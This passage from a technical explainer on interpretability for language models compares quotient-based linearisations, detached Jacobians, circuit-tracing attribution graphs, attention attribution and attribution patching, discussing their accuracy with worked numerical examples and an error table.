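At z = 1, multiplying z by the quotient gives the correct output, 0.731, while multiplying it by the slope gives 0.928. If z rises to 1.1, the output rises by 0.094. The slope predicts a rise of 0.093, and the quotient predicts 0.073. At z = -2, the output falls as z rises, but the quotient predicts an increase.

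Using a constant as well as a slope solves part of the problem. Near z = 1, the line 0.928z - 0.197 matches both the activation function's output and its response to small changes in z. But the constant comes from the function's curvature, so it can't be attributed to any input or bias.

The difference is greatest for normalisation. RMSNorm turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into about (0.85, 1.13). Since scaling the input has no effect, the ordinary Jacobian times the input is zero. A matrix with the divisor frozen at its value for (3, 4) gives the right output there, but twice the right output at (6, 8).

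Gated products can also be frozen in more than one way. Suppose the two factors are 2 and 3, so the product is 6. Freezing the first factor credits the whole output to the second, and freezing the second does the reverse. A third option is to give each factor half the credit. All three reproduce the output at the original input, but unlike a ReLU network's effective matrix, none stays exact for nearby inputs.

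### The detached Jacobian

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) applies quotients to whole language models. Golden changed the backward pass to treat the normalisation divisors, the attention weights and the gate factors in the activation functions as constants, which is called detaching them from the gradient. For SwiGLU, the detached term is the entire SiLU(u) factor. The forward pass stays the same.

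The result is a detached Jacobian with one matrix J_i for each input token, and the model's output vector, before the logits, is

y = the sum, over tokens i, of J_i x_i

where x_i is the token's embedding. The formula has no constant because the linear layers of these models have no biases.

An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), reports a relative error of about 10^-6 for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 in 32-bit arithmetic, and about 10^-3 in 16-bit arithmetic. In the later version, 64-bit arithmetic reduced the error to below 10^-13. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the embeddings did not give a result close to the output. The algebra already guarantees these results, so they confirm that the code works but reveal little about the models.

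The matrices' singular vectors are more informative. Golden matched them to the closest tokens for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", after which Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The output-side vectors matched possible next words such as "most" and "first", and some input-side vectors matched "bridge" and "Marin". Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank of the first token's matrix was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B, so one direction dominated almost completely.

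Golden concludes that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. The evidence for this is weaker than for the bias-free denoisers of Mohan and colleagues, where the matrix was the network's true Jacobian. Singular values describe how a matrix responds to all possible inputs, but the detached Jacobian reproduces the model's output for only one input. A rank-one matrix can do the same, since y x^T/‖x‖² maps input x to output y. A low-rank detached Jacobian therefore does not show that the model responds to only a few directions.

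Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian changes greatly over a short distance, but considers this less of a problem because prompts consist of discrete tokens. That is reasonable for embeddings, but hidden activations vary continuously, and researchers often change them.

In a pilot experiment, Golden applied the matrix to a different input from the one it was computed for. He computed it at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", multiplied it by the embeddings of a new prompt and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper gives one example for each of three models and does not compare the method to adding a fixed vector. This comparison matters because a matrix close to rank one turns almost every embedding into a multiple of the same vector.

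### Attribution graphs with fixed attention

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) replaces a model's MLPs with units that have on/off gates, so it needs no quotients for the MLPs. The units belong to a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the MLPs' outputs. These units are called features. Most are off for any given token, and people can often tell what they represent. A feature outputs its pre-activation if that value exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise.

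For one prompt, the researchers record the model's attention weights and normalisation divisors, along with the transcoder's errors, and hold all of them constant. Only additions and fixed matrices then lie between one feature and the next. The pre-activation of a feature t is therefore

the sum, over sources s, of a_s × w(s, t)

The sources are earlier features, token embeddings and the recorded errors. If source s is a feature, a_s is its activation, and the weight w(s, t) combines the output weights of s, the frozen matrices between s and t, and the input weights of t. This weight is a sum over paths through attention heads and skip connections, like the path formula for the effective matrix. Each product a_s × w(s, t) is the value of the edge from s to t in an attribution graph, which the researchers prune until it is small enough to read. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*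 (2025) announced a library for building these graphs for open-weight models.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph for "36+59=" showed separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit but kept the tens digit. Reversing the features for 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 in the same way would give 92.

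For a broader test, they removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The graphs' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also made the same change in the original model and in the frozen version, and compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The sizes of the effects differed even more than their directions. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. This fits the example above, where a frozen divisor doubles an output that should stay the same.

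These tests are easier to pass than they may seem, because the researchers also froze attention in the original model. They note that this makes direct effects between features nearly certain to match, so the experiments mainly test indirect effects. They also often had to push features to negative values, because setting them to zero changed the prediction too little. The results therefore support the graphs as descriptions of the main steps, but they do not show how accurately the graphs predict the effects of an intervention when attention can change.

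### Explaining where attention goes

Freezing attention also removes part of the explanation. A feature that affects the output only by directing attention gets no attribution, just as the switch in the earlier two-unit network got none for keeping its gates on. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph correctly traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it does not explain why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this omission makes the graphs "essentially useless".

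Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add an explanation of the attention scores. Before the softmax, a score is an inner product of two vectors, one from each position, and both are linear functions of the residual stream. If each position's residual stream is a sum of features, the score is

the sum, over pairs (i, j), of a_i b_j × q(i, j)

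plus terms for biases and errors. Here a_i and b_j are feature activations at the attending position and the attended one, and q(i, j) depends only on the head's weights and the two features' directions.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle at the earlier "Sally" with related features at the final position. When Kamath and colleagues reduced these features at "Sally" only in the attention scores of 3–10% of the model's heads, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. In a multiple-choice question, the heads attended to the option with active "correct answer" features, and changing those features changed the model's choice.

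With transcoders, the number of paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore used features of the residual stream at every layer, which limits each edge to one attention layer. But the edges now pass through the original MLPs, so their effects are no longer linear and may apply only to one prompt. The method also explains individual attention scores, not the softmax competition between positions, so finding out why a head did not attend to another position still takes manual work.

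### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Activation patching is a standard way to find out what a component of a language model does. Researchers run the model on two similar prompts, replace the component's activation in one run with its activation from the other, and measure how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching takes much less computation because it uses one backward pass to estimate all the effects, multiplying the gradient by the change δ in each activation. In a ReLU network with the logits as output, the estimate is A_l δ, the prediction of the frozen matrix.

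In an early comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Syed, Rager and Conmy found that the linear estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were typically about twice the size of those effects. When they gradually changed the activation for one outlier, the effect levelled off while the linear estimate kept growing.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimates with measured effects in 14 combinations of model and task. Their score is the average error for the five components with the largest measured effects, divided by the range of the measured effects. It ranged from 7.4% to 68.7%. They also tested a correction for curvature,

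½ δ^T H δ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. In a ReLU network, a logit has no curvature within a linear region, so this correction would be zero however many gates the change flips. In a smooth network, the gates move gradually, and the curvature at the starting point gives some warning of what a larger change will do.

In the table's name task, the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and the second prompt swaps the names. In the fact task, a random word replaces one word of the prompt. The last column uses integrated gradients, with the old activation as the baseline.

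| Model and task | Gradient | One correction | Correction in five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

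On the name task, a single correction made the estimate for Pythia-410M much worse because the changes were too large. The same can happen with one SiLU neuron. If z rises from 1 to 3, the slope predicts an increase of 1.86 and the correction raises this to 2.46, but the true increase is 2.13. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one avoids most of the overshoot.

Most of the curvature came from later layers. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (0.04) between the curvature of a neuron's activation function and the curvature of the whole network's output. Using the neuron's curvature alone gave errors above 750%. Looking only at the component that changes is therefore not enough to judge an estimate.

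The large remaining errors on the fact task are harder to explain. With enough points, integrated gradients should give the exact effect. Yet ten points hardly reduced the error on this task, and for Pythia-410M on the name task, the error was still 18.8% with about 40 points. Either the gradient changes abruptly along the path, or something other than curvature contributes to these errors.

The errors can come mostly from a few components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang report in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error. Each component's error tended to be similar across prompts, so measuring a component's true effect on a few prompts can help correct its estimates for other prompts.

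Reliability also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines models that control robots using images and written instructions. For one model, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was only 0.09 and not statistically significant. For changes to the direction in an instruction, the gradient predicted a larger positive effect than for any other kind of change, but the measured effect was negative.

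### When the quotient predicts better

Quotients can predict the effect of patching better than gradients do, although they mispredict small changes. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) estimated this effect by multiplying the change in each activation by a coefficient from a modified backward pass. Like Golden, they froze attention weights, normalisation divisors and the gate factor in smooth activation functions, but they split the credit for gated products equally between the two factors. On 100 prompt pairs from the name task, the correlation between the estimated and measured effects of MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large was 0.956 for their method and 0.006 for the ordinary gradient.

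Part of the reason may be that patching often makes large changes. For an activation function that returns 0 at 0, the quotient is the average slope between 0 and z, so it exactly predicts the effect of moving a pre-activation from z to 0. If a SiLU neuron's pre-activation falls from 1 to 0, its output falls by 0.731, while the slope at 1 predicts a fall of 0.928. If the pre-activation rises from -2 to 0, the output rises by 0.238, while the slope at -2 predicts a fall of 0.18. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) limits the rule to activation functions that return 0 at 0, since for others the quotient would grow without limit as z approaches 0.

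This explanation covers only single neurons, and a patch rarely sets every later pre-activation to zero. Jafari and colleagues blame noisy gradients in deep networks and, for the residual stream, normalisation. Their method improved the estimates less for attention outputs. A high correlation also does not guarantee that the estimates are the right size, since estimates that are all ten times too large would still have a correlation of 1 with the true values.

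The effect of freezing attention weights depends on the intervention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that replacing a model's whole state at one point kept 90% of its effect when attention weights were frozen. When the researchers replaced only the part of the state along a direction trained for that purpose, much of the effect outside the intended route came from changes in attention weights.

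A gradient can miss such changes when an attention weight starts out small. If the weight is 0.01, raising its score by 4.6 increases the weight to 0.50, but a linear estimate from the starting slope gives only 0.056.
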